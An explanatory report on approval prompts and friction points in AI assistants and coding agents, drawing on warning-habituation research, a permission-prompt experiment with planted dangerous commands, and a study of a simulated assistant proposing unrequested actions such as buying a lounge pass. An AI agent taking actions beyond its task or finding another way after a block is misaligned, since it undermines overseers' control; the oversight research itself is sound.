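# Deliberate friction in embedded AI assistants: which checks restore scrutiny

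## Where a person can be made to stop before an AI draft takes effect

Deliberate friction is a step that software designers add so that an action requires some time or effort before it takes effect, such as a dialog that asks whether to delete a file. It matters again because of embedded assistants, which are AI systems that write or act inside the tool where people work, such as a code editor, word processor or mail program. The assistant produces a draft, and the person accepts, changes or rejects it. Accepting it often takes one keystroke. A friction point is a step deliberately placed between the draft and its effect, and the practical question is whether people catch bad drafts there or click past it.

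Making users work harder does not guarantee that they pay more attention. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, reviewed 24 papers on human-computer interaction and collected 73 designs that slow or interrupt a user. Most make the user contribute something, withhold content for a time, or change how content appears on screen. Chen and Gero discarded several of the versions they built for chatbots, including one that randomly switched letters between upper and lower case and one that made the text shake. Both slowed reading, but the effort went into deciphering the screen. They call friction productive only when it directs effort towards the task, the user's own reasoning or the generated content.

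### One draft in each of three tools

In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, the assistant GitHub Copilot shows suggestions at the cursor as dimmed "ghost text", sometimes the rest of a line and sometimes a whole block. According to Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, Tab accepts the whole suggestion, Escape dismisses it, and a two-key combination accepts only the next word. The editor also has a setting that delays suggestions, but the default delay is zero. Accepting a whole suggestion therefore takes one keystroke, whether it is one line or thirty. The University of Delaware warns students in its course material that this makes it easy to accept code they did not read.

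The mistake is easy to reverse at this point, because the undo command removes the text as quickly as Tab inserted it. It gets harder to reverse with each later step, and each step is another place to stop. The programmer saves and runs the file, then records the change in the project's history (a commit), often after selecting which changes to include (a staged commit). A pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into the shared code, gives colleagues a chance to review them.

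The order is different when Copilot works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps by itself. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* describes edits that are labeled "pending" until the user presses Keep or Undo, but are already on disk and used when the program runs. Staging a change counts as keeping it, so a programmer who stages a batch of files accepts their pending edits without pressing Keep. Changes that the agent makes through terminal commands never appear in the list of pending edits. The editor also takes a snapshot of affected files before each request. Restoring a snapshot brings back the files, but it cannot undo a network request or a deployment.

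When a user of Google Docs asks Gemini, Google's assistant, to make an introduction more concise, the proposed changes appear in the text itself. According to Google's *Write & edit with Gemini in Docs*, the user can accept them one at a time or press "Accept all" or "Reject all". 9to5Google (2026) reported that other people who share the document cannot see the edits until the user accepts them. In an older interface, the rewritten text appears in a pop-up window with buttons to replace the original, insert the new text below it, or close the window. Google cautions that a user who asks for another version there cannot return to the previous one, but the original paragraph stays in the document.

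According to Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word*, Copilot changes the document directly, and a dissatisfied user has to undo the change or go back to an earlier version of the file. Keeping the new text therefore requires no action, but rejecting it does. The exception is when the document is shared and Copilot is drawing on the user's files and mail through a service named Work IQ. Copilot must then show a preview in the chat and wait for confirmation before changing the document. Microsoft says this is to prevent accidental disclosure to collaborators, which is a different aim from catching bad prose.

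Word's Track Changes can restore a decision on each edit, and Copilot follows this setting when it is on. Microsoft has given conflicting accounts of whether Copilot can turn it on. Hendrich (2026), in *Copilot in Word*, announced that it could, and Microsoft scheduled the worldwide release for June and early July 2026. But Microsoft's help page still lists turning on Track Changes among the things Copilot cannot do. According to the same page, Copilot may also delete a reader's comment when it rewrites the paragraph the comment is attached to.

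Email has the fewest steps between an AI draft and its effect, and that effect is the hardest to reverse. In Gmail's "Help me write", the user types an instruction, reads the draft and presses Insert, according to Abilene Christian University's *How do I use Gemini in Gmail?* Google's *New refinement capabilities allow custom editing with Help me write in Gmail* (2026) announces that users can also revise the draft in their own words and undo or redo each revision. Suggested Replies are faster because one click produces a whole reply in the user's style, which the user can refine before approving, according to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*. With either feature, the person still has to press Send. Until then the draft is private and easy to discard. Gmail lets the sender cancel for a few seconds afterwards, and then the message goes to the recipient.

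Accepting a draft takes only a key press or a click in all three tools, but the consequences of accepting a wrong one differ greatly. The table shows where the main friction points fall along the path.

| Friction point | Where it sits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Required first answer | Before the draft appears | The user writes a tentative answer first |
| Holdback on the draft | Between generation and display | A delay before a code suggestion appears |
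| Plan approval | Before the assistant starts work | A coding agent outlines its steps and waits |
| Permission prompt | Before a single action | A dialog asks whether to run a command |
| Preview or diff | Between draft and acceptance | Suggested edits in Google Docs |
| Required reason | At acceptance | The user states why the draft is right |
| Staged commit | After the file changes, before the project's history does | The programmer selects changes to record |
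| Pull request | Before a change joins the shared code | A colleague reviews it |
| Holdback on the effect | Between acceptance and effect | The cancellation period after Send |

A diff shows what an edit added, removed or changed. Required answers and required reasons are forms of cognitive forcing, a design approach that makes people reason before they can accept a suggestion. A holdback is a delay or condition on showing a draft or on letting an accepted draft take effect.

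### Defaults in late 2026

Most people leave most settings alone, so the default largely decides which of these stops a user encounters. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists three permission levels for Copilot's agent in VS Code, with "Manual permissions" as the default. At this level, common commands that only read data run without a prompt, while risky ones, such as those that delete files, bring up a permission prompt. "Allow Once" is preselected, and a menu beside it lets the user grant permission for the session or permanently. Users can switch to "Assisted permissions", where a language model assesses each action and refers only those it does not approve to the user, or to "Allow all". Sessions that run in a separate working copy of the project always use "Allow all". In some older sessions, VS Code can also keep an agent's edits automatically after a countdown, though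 this is off by default, according to Microsoft's *AI settings reference*.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a looser default inside VS Code. It edits project files and runs routine commands without asking for approval, but stops to ask before it uses the internet or acts outside the project.

In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*). Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" instead (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Enterprise customers had to opt in at launch. In auto mode, a second model checks each action and blocks those it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude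 Code goes back to asking the user. In late October, Anthropic began extending this default to most of its Claude apps. Claude Code also saves the state of the code before every user prompt, so users can undo mistaken changes to files.

In April 2026, Microsoft made direct, multi-step editing the standard Copilot experience in Word, Excel and PowerPoint (*Copilot's agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available*, 2026). In Google Docs, the user still has to accept suggestions, and in Gmail, the user still has to press Send on a draft. Claude Code and Word have therefore moved towards acting before a person decides, with an automated check or an undo command in place of that decision.

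### How approval designs differ

The problem is most acute with agents because they ask for decisions so often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) catalogued 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 pause during a task to ask the user for a decision.

Most of those products ask the user to approve a single command or call. Some ask for approval of a diff or an extension of the agent's permissions. Devin, an autonomous coding agent, asks for one decision on its plan and another on the finished pull request. Approval may be required for every command, for every use of a tool, or once for a whole session. A product may ask before every action, or only when an action matches a list of dangerous patterns or would leave the sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the harm the agent can do. Microsoft's Agent Framework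 lets an agent escalate a decision when its confidence is low.

The most common approval prompt in production offers "allow", "deny" and "always allow", which remembers the user's approval. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the user edit the action before approving it, and a few products accept written comments. "Always allow" is also the most common defence against approval fatigue, but Wang and colleagues consider it the worst over the long run, because each click adds to the actions that run unseen and few products help the user reduce them again. They rate sandboxing higher, citing an Anthropic figure of 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code when actions inside the sandbox need no approval, but this gain depends on someone having set the sandbox's boundary correctly.

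Their most useful observation is that users see the least information in the approvals they give most often. Diffs and plans provide the most information, but they accompany rarer kinds of approval. The everyday prompt to approve one command usually shows the raw command on a single line or only asks whether to allow the action.

Wang and colleagues worked from public documentation and ran no user study, so their catalogue covers what products offer but not how people use it. They credit runtime approval with a strong security guarantee because every sensitive action needs explicit consent, yet in the same passage they describe users turning into "OK-button machines". These judgements are hard to reconcile, because consent protects nobody unless the person giving it has checked the action. The catalogue is also partly out of date. In April, Wang and colleagues found no product that screened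 actions by estimated risk in the way researchers had proposed, but assisted permissions in VS Code and auto mode in Claude Code now come close.

### Why accepting everything is usually cheapest

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking, affects experts as well as novices. Chen and Gero cite an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which a language model's suggestions made expert annotators 133.5% faster, but also pulled their decisions towards the model's and led them to overlook several rare but important concepts. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a synthesis of about 50 papers, similarly describe college students who accepted incorrect code from Copilot without reviewing it properly. They attribute part of the problem to the volume of output. An assistant produces long, fluent text in seconds,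 but checking it takes effort, so people treat fluency, length and speed as signs that the text is right.

Laziness is not needed to explain this. Suppose that 2 proposals in 100 are bad and that checking one takes 30 seconds. Checking all of them takes 50 minutes. If a bad proposal that slips through costs 20 minutes to repair, even a flawless checker spends 50 minutes to save 40. In general, checking pays only when

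*p* × *h* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the share of bad proposals, *h* the chance that a check finds the fault, *L* the loss from a fault that gets through and *c* the cost of one check. With these invented figures the loss must exceed 25 minutes for a perfect checker, and 50 minutes for one who finds half the faults. Rejecting has a further price, because the person must then write the code or the reply by hand. The loss, meanwhile, may fall on a colleague or a customer, in which case it hardly enters the user's own sum. Repetition makes matters worse through habituation, the weakening of a response to a stimulus that keeps returning.

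A friction point can change this balance by making the check easier or more likely to succeed. If it only makes acceptance slower, the person has no more reason to check the draft.

### Four measures and a test

Product makers can easily count the approval rate, the share of all proposals, good and bad, that people accept, but it is a poor measure of attention. Suppose 2 of 100 proposals are bad. A perfect reviewer rejects those 2 and approves 98%, while an inattentive reviewer approves 100%. A reviewer who rejects 2 proposals at random also approves 98%, but will almost always let both bad ones through. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether they review the prompts carefully.

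Two other rates distinguish these reviewers. The catch rate, the share of bad proposals that people stop, is 100% for the perfect reviewer, zero for the inattentive one and 2% on average for the one who rejects at random. The false-rejection rate is the share of good proposals that people turn down. Passi and colleagues call the corresponding errors overreliance (accepting incorrect output) and underreliance (rejecting correct output).

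To calculate either rate, someone has to know which proposals were bad. In ordinary work nobody has a complete list, because some faults never surface. Researchers therefore plant known faults, called seeded errors, among the proposals. Planted faults may be more obvious than natural ones, however, and a large number of them may put people on guard. Drafts can also be partly wrong. Passi and colleagues point out that most studies treat an output as wholly right or wholly wrong, whereas a generated email may have a sound argument and a wrong date. If a person accepts that email but corrects the date, a fair count has to record the error as caught.

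The fourth measure, sensitivity, written d′, combines the two rates:

d′ = z(acceptance rate of good proposals) − z(acceptance rate of bad proposals)

The function z converts a rate into standard-normal units, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who accepts good and bad proposals equally often scores zero, however strict or lenient they are.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people accept 95% of good proposals and 80% of bad ones, which gives a d′ of 0.80. One new approval screen doubles the catch rate, from 20% to 40%, but triples the false-rejection rate, from 5% to 15%. With a d′ of 0.78, people reject more proposals but are no better at telling good from bad. A different screen also raises the catch rate to 40% but raises false rejections only to 6%, which gives a d′ of 1.30.

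It follows that any kind of friction point restores scrutiny if it raises the catch rate by more than the false rejection rate, with both measured in z units, which amounts to a higher d′. In percentage points, the first screen would look like a success because it raised the catch rate by 20 points and the false rejection rate by only 10. But good proposals vastly outnumber bad ones. If 2 in 100 are bad, that screen stops on average 0.4 more bad proposals per hundred and rejects 9.8 more good ones. A study that reports only the catch rate can't show whether scrutiny was restored, since a person who refuses everything catches every bad draft.

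## Why repeated warnings stop being read, and which designs last longer

Researchers have spent about twenty years measuring how often people click through security warnings and why. Many of them blame habituation, in which a person looks less at a warning after seeing it repeatedly, without deciding to. Habituation is easily confused with tiredness, which makes a person respond less to everything. It is also confused with the effect of false alarms, since a person who has met many of them may sensibly decide that the next warning is probably false too.

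### How attention fades

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) uses a theory from 1970 to explain why people stop reading repeated warnings. When someone first sees a dialog, the brain stores a mental model of it, then automatically compares whatever appears next with that model. If the two match, the brain relies on the model and suppresses its response, so the person examines less of the screen. If they don't match, attention returns. The model also fades when the dialog doesn't appear for a while, and the response partly recovers. A dialog that looks the same as before can therefore get little attention even when it contains a new and dangerous request.

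The brain's response to a repeated warning starts weakening early and continues to weaken. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, scanned the brains of 22 people while showing them 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screens, six times each. Activity in the visual areas fell steadily with repetition. In a few regions, warnings produced a stronger response than ordinary screens, but the response to warnings weakened at a similar rate. Activity rose in two regions that are more active when the mind wanders. New screens still produced a strong response late in the session, so tiredness does not explain the decline.

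Vance and colleagues extended this kind of experiment over a working week. Fifteen people lay in a scanner for about half an hour a day and rated the severity of warnings while an eye tracker followed their gaze. They saw 40 warnings four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half appeared in four versions, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggling motion or a zoom. The average number of places where participants' eyes rested fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight. It declined more slowly for the warnings that changed appearance, but recovered no more overnight than it did for the others.

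### Three weeks of app permissions

Looking less at a warning does no harm if people already know the right answer. To find out whether behavior also changes, Vance and colleagues ran a field experiment on students' own Android phones. They built an app store, told the students it belonged to somebody else, and asked them to install and rank three apps each weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app required. The researchers had told the students never to install an app that required any of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card, and had made them pass a quiz on the rule.

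The analysis covers 102 students, who saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day. For 55 of them the warning always looked the same, and for the other 47 its appearance kept changing. Of the 7,248 warnings, 2,695 listed a forbidden permission. These were seeded errors, so the share that students refused is a catch rate. That rate started at 87% in both groups. By the end of the three weeks, it had fallen to 55% with the unchanging warning and 76% with the changing one.

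That is a steep fall after about 70 warnings per person. Habituation may not be the only cause. Nobody lost photos or money after installing a forbidden app, so students may have learned that the danger was not real. But this was true of both groups, so it cannot explain the 21-point gap between them. Vance and colleagues do not report how often students refused harmless apps, so we don't know how well students told forbidden apps from harmless ones. The changing design also needed regular updates. The researchers made 16 versions and gave each student a new set of four every four days. Even so, students who saw the changing design missed nearly twice as many forbidden permissions at the end as at the start.

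Habituation can also spread from one dialog to another. For *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues asked 600 online workers to sort pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. After each picture, workers had to click "continue" on a small notification showing their score. After either the first or the fifteenth picture, a different message appeared instead. Some workers saw a browser warning that a website wanted to know their location, which closely resembled the score notification. Based on the researchers' model, about 25% of workers allowed this when they saw it first, compared with about 46% after 14 score notifications. The increase was smaller for a similar-looking warning about a browser extension. There was no reliable change for two messages that looked quite different, one about saving a program and one about opening a spreadsheet with macros.

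To control for tiredness, other workers saw a picture that looked nothing like the notification, and they responded no faster after the fifteenth picture than after the first. The evidence on the role of appearance is weaker, because the messages differed in what they asked as well as in how they looked, and very few workers accepted the two unfamiliar-looking ones at any point. Still, the finding suggests that people can pay less attention to a prompt even the first time they see it, if the same program has already shown them enough harmless dialogs in the same style.

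### Twenty-five million browser warnings

In laboratory studies up to 2013, most participants clicked through browser warnings. But in one of these studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced their decision, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, avoided this problem by counting responses to warnings during ordinary browsing. They used anonymized reports from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to send them. The reports covered 25,405,944 warnings, nearly all from May and June 2013.

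| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings, all but Chrome's certificate warning. Browsers show certificate warnings when they cannot confirm that they have reached the real website over a secure connection. The cause may be an attacker intercepting the traffic or just a badly configured server. Malware and phishing warnings come from a list of known bad sites that is very rarely wrong, so users are almost always right to obey them. This difference in accuracy probably explains much of why people heed some types of warning more than others. In the earlier calculation, false alarms lower *p*, the share of cases that are really bad, which makes checking less worthwhile.

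Part of the 37-point gap between the two browsers' certificate warnings comes from how click-throughs were counted. Firefox remembered an exception once the user had made one, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a person who leaves one suspect site but visits another nine times. For the same behavior, Firefox would record two warnings and one click-through, or 50%, while Chrome would record ten warnings and nine click-throughs, or 90%. The repeated warnings may also have taught Chrome users to pay less attention.

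Chrome also gave users no way to click through to certain important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter, when their certificates failed. These blocks made up 20% of its certificate warnings, compared with 1% in Firefox, and Akhawe and Felt left them out of the click-through rate. If users would have been careful on those sites anyway, leaving the blocks out raises Chrome's rate. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 points.

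The timing data are consistent with warning fatigue. The most common certificate error in Chrome was an unknown issuer. Users clicked through it 81.8% of the time, and half of those clicks came within about 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates were much rarer, and users clicked through them only 57.4% of the time and took about a second longer. Some users were clearly still thinking, because they unticked a default option in Firefox's final dialog that made the exception permanent 21.3% of the time.

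None of these figures measures the share of real attacks that users caught, because the browsers had no record of which certificate warnings came from real attacks. A user who clicked through may have made a mistake or correctly judged that the server was just badly run.

### Added clicks and a prominent safe choice

Akhawe and Felt found little sign that the extra clicks designers often add to warnings make people reconsider. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed the warnings more often. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks, and about 85% of the people who reached the last dialog confirmed it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide when the warning appears and that further clicks merely carry out that decision. However, they did not design the study to test this, and the two browsers differed in many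 other ways.

A follow-up experiment, *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014), removed most of those differences by showing copies of the Firefox warning inside Chrome. It tested six designs against the existing warning over 130,754 impressions. Three of the designs added a picture of a policeman, a criminal or a red traffic light to the Chrome warning. Psychologists had found that people behave more cooperatively near images of watching eyes, but none of the pictures changed the click-through rate by more than 1.4 percentage points from the original 67.9%.

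The copy of the Firefox warning lowered the rate to 56.1%. Removing its human figure or redrawing it in Google's house style made no difference. To get past the copy, users first had to click "I Understand the Risks", which revealed the button to proceed, and 98% of those who made the first click also made the second. The real Firefox warning had a third step, a dialog with more technical information, and about 15% of the people who reached it turned back. Felt and colleagues conclude that a trivial extra step does almost nothing and that a more complicated one may do more. They attribute 12 to 20 points of the 37-point gap to design.

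The 98% figure counts only people who made the first click, so it excludes anyone who saw no obvious way to continue and gave up. Hiding a button may therefore stop more people than just those who click once and then turn back.

The same problem affects the most successful redesign. In 2014, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues rewrote Chrome's certificate warning in plain language and changed its layout (*Improving SSL Warnings*). The safe choice became a bright blue button, and the link to continue became dark gray text that appeared only after a click on "Advanced". In a field experiment on test versions of Chrome, 30.9% of users heeded the old warning. The new text alone raised this to 32.1%, and the new text and layout together raised it to 58.3%. A version with a yellow background, meant to look more alarming than the gray one, reached only 53.3%.

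After Google released the gray version to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. The wording had contributed about one point and the layout about 26. But the layout combined two changes, a prominent safe button and an extra click to reach the unsafe one. Felt and colleagues put the effect of such extra steps at 2% to 15%, depending on their complexity, and clicking "Advanced" is about as simple as a step can be. The button's prominence therefore probably produced most of the layout's effect. Felt and colleagues did not test a version with the blue button and the link to continue in plain view, which would have separated the two effects.

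People also obeyed the new warning without understanding it much better. In a survey, Felt and colleagues asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email risked malware or a hacker reading the email. With the new text, 49% correctly chose the hacker, compared with 38% with the old text, but random guessing between the two answers would have done as well. Users became more cautious about both attacks and misconfigured servers, but nothing in the results suggests that they got better at telling them apart. Browser makers can accept this because they want people to heed every certificate warning, even a false one, so that website owners have a reason to fix their certificates.

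### Dialogs that make people handle the text

Another approach is to direct the added effort to the one piece of text that matters. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested this on 2,277 online workers who believed they were reviewing games. One game seemed to need a browser plugin, and a dialog in one of several new designs asked whether to install it. Half of the viewers saw the publisher listed as "Microsoft Corporation", and the others saw "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with zeros in place of two letters. Each person saw only one dialog, so habituation to the new designs played no part.

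The plain dialog showed the publisher's name. One alternative printed it in yellow on black. Others disabled the install option until the user had waited five seconds while a highlight moved to the name, swiped the mouse across the name, or typed it out. The user could cancel at any time. The experiment included both good and bad publishers, so every measure used for AI drafts can be calculated. The last column comes from a separate experiment on repetition.

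| Dialog | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | d′ | Noticed new text after many repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 39% | 37% | 0.06 | 14% |
| Yellow on black | 61% | 35% | 0.64 | 15% |
| Highlight and five-second wait | 69% | 40% | 0.73 | 59% |
| Swipe across the name | 64% | 44% | 0.50 | 58% |
| Type the name | 68% | 40% | 0.70 | 74% |

With the plain dialog, people were about as likely to install the plugin from the fake publisher as from the real one. The other designs made them much better at telling the two apart, while causing few extra rejections of the real publisher's plugin. Some of those rejections may not have been mistakes, since a person can have good reasons for not wanting a plugin.

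A dialog can get people to read the decisive word and still fail because they misjudge what it means. Of the 96 people who had to type the fake publisher's name, 31 installed the plugin anyway, and 23 of those 31 could pick out the fake publisher afterwards. In pilot tests, people who installed the plugin despite noticing the name often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

In a second experiment, with 573 people, the highlight and a ten-second wait led people to refuse more requests without making them better at judging which to refuse. This time the game asked for permission to store a cookie, which is harmless, or for access to all the user's files. With the plain dialog, the catch rate was 49% and the false-rejection rate was 43%, for a d′ of 0.17. With the highlight and the wait, the catch rate rose to 81%, but the false-rejection rate rose to 76%, and d′ was 0.16.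 People refused most requests of both kinds, perhaps because they didn't want to wait. The groups that saw the new designs had fewer than 40 people each, so the exact figures are uncertain, but Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also concluded that lengthening the wait from five to ten seconds had not helped.

The third experiment tested habituation. The researchers paid 872 people to dismiss as many copies of a dialog as they could in five minutes. A line of text in the dialog showed how many they had dismissed, which was of no use to them. About halfway through, the line changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. Only 14% of people with the plain dialog followed the instruction the first time it appeared, and about six in ten never did. The yellow-on-black text, which had worked so well at first sight, was now no better than plain text. All the designs that disabled the button did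 much better, from 44% for a combination of highlight and swipe to 74% for typing.

Clicking dialogs for money is very different from making a real security decision, and people annoyed by a disabled button had an extra reason to try the other one. The experiment also had no group with little repetition, so it could not show how much attention each design had lost. *Harder to Ignore?*, a 2014 replication by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, added such groups. Heavy repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change in a plain dialog to a third. Some of the designs that delayed the user also weakened, but the two that made people interact with the changing text did not.

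The designs that last longer also take more time. People took a median of 37 seconds to work out their first swipe. Once they had learned it, they took under five seconds, but the swipe still added three to four seconds to each dialog. At a hundred dialogs a day, that adds up to about six minutes, plus the irritation. Typing takes longer, and Bravo-Lillo and colleagues would reserve it for decisions where a mistake is especially serious.

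Petelka, Zou and Schaub applied a similar idea to email in *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is* (2019), an online experiment with 701 people. They compared the usual banner at the top of a suspicious message with warnings placed at the link. In the strictest version, the link did not work, and readers had to click the address shown in the warning instead. Warnings at the link led to fewer clicks on phishing links than the banner did, and the version that disabled the link worked best.

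### Blocks that are hard to override

If people ignore a warning, a designer can remove the option to continue. Chrome did this for its list of important sites, where a failed certificate almost certainly meant trouble. Such a block does not rely on attention, so habituation cannot weaken it, but it also stops people who have a good reason to continue.

In a randomized trial with 1,981 hospital clinicians, Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that was almost impossible to override. It appeared when clinicians in one group tried to order warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that can cause dangerous bleeding. These clinicians gave up the order after 57% of alerts, while the control group did so in about 14% of comparable cases. The alert changed behavior far more than most of the browser designs did.

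The researchers nevertheless stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. The combination is usually a mistake but is right for some patients, and the alert could not distinguish between these cases. Four delays in 194 alerts is a small share, but it was too many for a hospital. A near-total block has to be right almost every time, or the people it stops need a quick way to reach someone who can override it.

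### From security warnings to AI drafts

Habituation needs only repetition and a familiar look, so we should expect it with permission prompts, probably sooner than with browser warnings. Most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month, according to Felt and colleagues, which helps explain why the 2014 redesign kept its effect. A coding agent can ask for approval many times in an hour. Carry-over between dialogs is a particular concern because agents tend to use the same box for a command that lists files and for one that deletes them. A dangerous command should therefore look different from a routine one. Changing the appearance of every prompt at random would slow habituation for a while, but users then couldn't rely on appearance to recognize dangerous commands.

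Unlike security warnings, which appear because software has found something suspicious, most AI prompts appear whenever the assistant reaches a step that requires approval, even if nothing is wrong with it. Users therefore have little reason to expect a fault, and even less after fifty good proposals. Their situation is close to that of a Chrome user who repeatedly sees the same false alarm. Prompts that appear only after a risk check, as in VS Code's default mode, are rarer and more like real warnings, but their value depends on how accurate the check is.

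The "always allow" button is similar to Firefox's remembered exceptions, but a Firefox exception covered one certificate on one website, while permission for a type of command can cover actions the user has never seen.

The lesson about prominent safe buttons doesn't apply well to approval screens for AI proposals. People usually lose little by leaving a suspect website, but they lose useful work when they reject a good draft. Chrome's new warning layout and text together led about 27 more people in every 100 to turn back. If an approval screen had the same effect on good and bad proposals, and 2 in every 100 were bad, it would stop at most one more bad proposal per 100 and reject about 26 more good ones.

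Making people interact with the key text is more promising, but only where the designer knows which text is key. In the installation dialog, the key text was always the publisher's name. An email assistant could ask the sender to retype an outside recipient's address, and a coding agent could ask the user to type the name of the database it is about to delete. But the mistake in a forty-line code change or a long report may be anywhere, and typing out one line would draw attention away from the rest.

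## How often permission prompts catch a dangerous action

To catch a mistake at a permission prompt, the user has to notice the one bad command among dozens of harmless ones.

### What triggers a prompt, and what turns it off

In manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions, but not before shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) that only read data, such as listing a folder or searching a file. It does ask before running any command that it can't fully interpret or that is longer than 10,000 characters.

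An example permission prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows a short description, "Run the test suite", above the command, "npm test". The user can approve it, approve it and stop being asked about commands that start the same way, approve it and switch to auto mode, or refuse. Three of the four options run the command, and two of those three also reduce the number of later prompts. If the user refuses and types a reason, the agent receives it and continues working. If the user refuses without giving a reason, the agent stops, so only approval lets the user answer quickly without interrupting the task.

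When a user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule that applies to every later session in that project. The same choice for file edits lasts only until the session ends. Users can also write rules by hand. Each rule matches the text of a command, with an asterisk standing for any text. A rule for "git log *" covers only commands that display a project's history, while "git *" covers everything the version-control program Git can do, including discarding work. A rule for "python *" is broader still, since a Python script can delete files, send data over the internet or start other programs.

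Users can also reduce prompts for a whole session. One mode described in Anthropic's *Permission modes* automatically approves file edits inside the project and common commands for moving and deleting files there. Another mode, "bypass permissions", skips nearly all prompts and safety checks. Anthropic recommends it only in an isolated environment where the agent can't cause damage.

### One dangerous command per session

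In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people use permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

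The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic also gave the commands to the classifier, the second model in auto mode, and it blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
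| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5% (middle column). If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and a tester, the catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Six is a small number, and people might answer differently if they knew that a classifier had already checked the command. Still, the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been no easier for people to catch than other dangerous commands.

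Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. Habituation could explain the testers' decline, but so could tiredness or a reasonable guess that the next prompt would be as harmless as the earlier ones. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who clicked fastest may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was randomized.

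Repetition within the session can't explain most of the failures, because even early on, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. Some may have brought the habit of approving prompts from their daily work. They also had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs and the vendor would have had to deal with a deleted database. The setting may have made them feel safe, as in the early laboratory studies of browser warnings. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and the commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous. A developer guarding a real project may do better than 13.6%, but would have to do far better to match the classifier.

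Planting one error per person avoids putting testers on guard, but one answer gives almost no information about how good a particular tester is.

More seriously, Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so their sensitivity can't be calculated. Their d′ would be about 0.8 if they refused 3% of harmless commands, but zero if they refused 13.6%, in which case the 143 catches would be no better than random refusals. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands from these sessions the classifier would have blocked, so the testers and the classifier can't be compared on sensitivity. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it published when announcing that auto mode would become the default.

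### Everyday actions in plain language

In an independent experiment that measured both kinds of error, people did much better. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were needed for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

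The 34 people who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the unrequested ones and refused 5.9% of the necessary ones. Those averages give a d′, a measure of how well people distinguished the two, of about 1.8. For another group of 44, a model allowed eight of the necessary actions and referred the other three, along with all seven unrequested ones, to the user. This group stopped 53.9% of the unrequested actions, even though they had only ten prompts to answer. They spent about 12 seconds per prompt, compared with 8 in the first group, but their ten prompts were also the harder decisions.

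In the second group, the model had flagged every unrequested action, and people then approved nearly half of them. "Assisted permissions" in VS Code similarly refers actions to a person when an automated screen finds them doubtful. Claude Code's auto mode usually blocks the action itself and leaves the agent to find another way.

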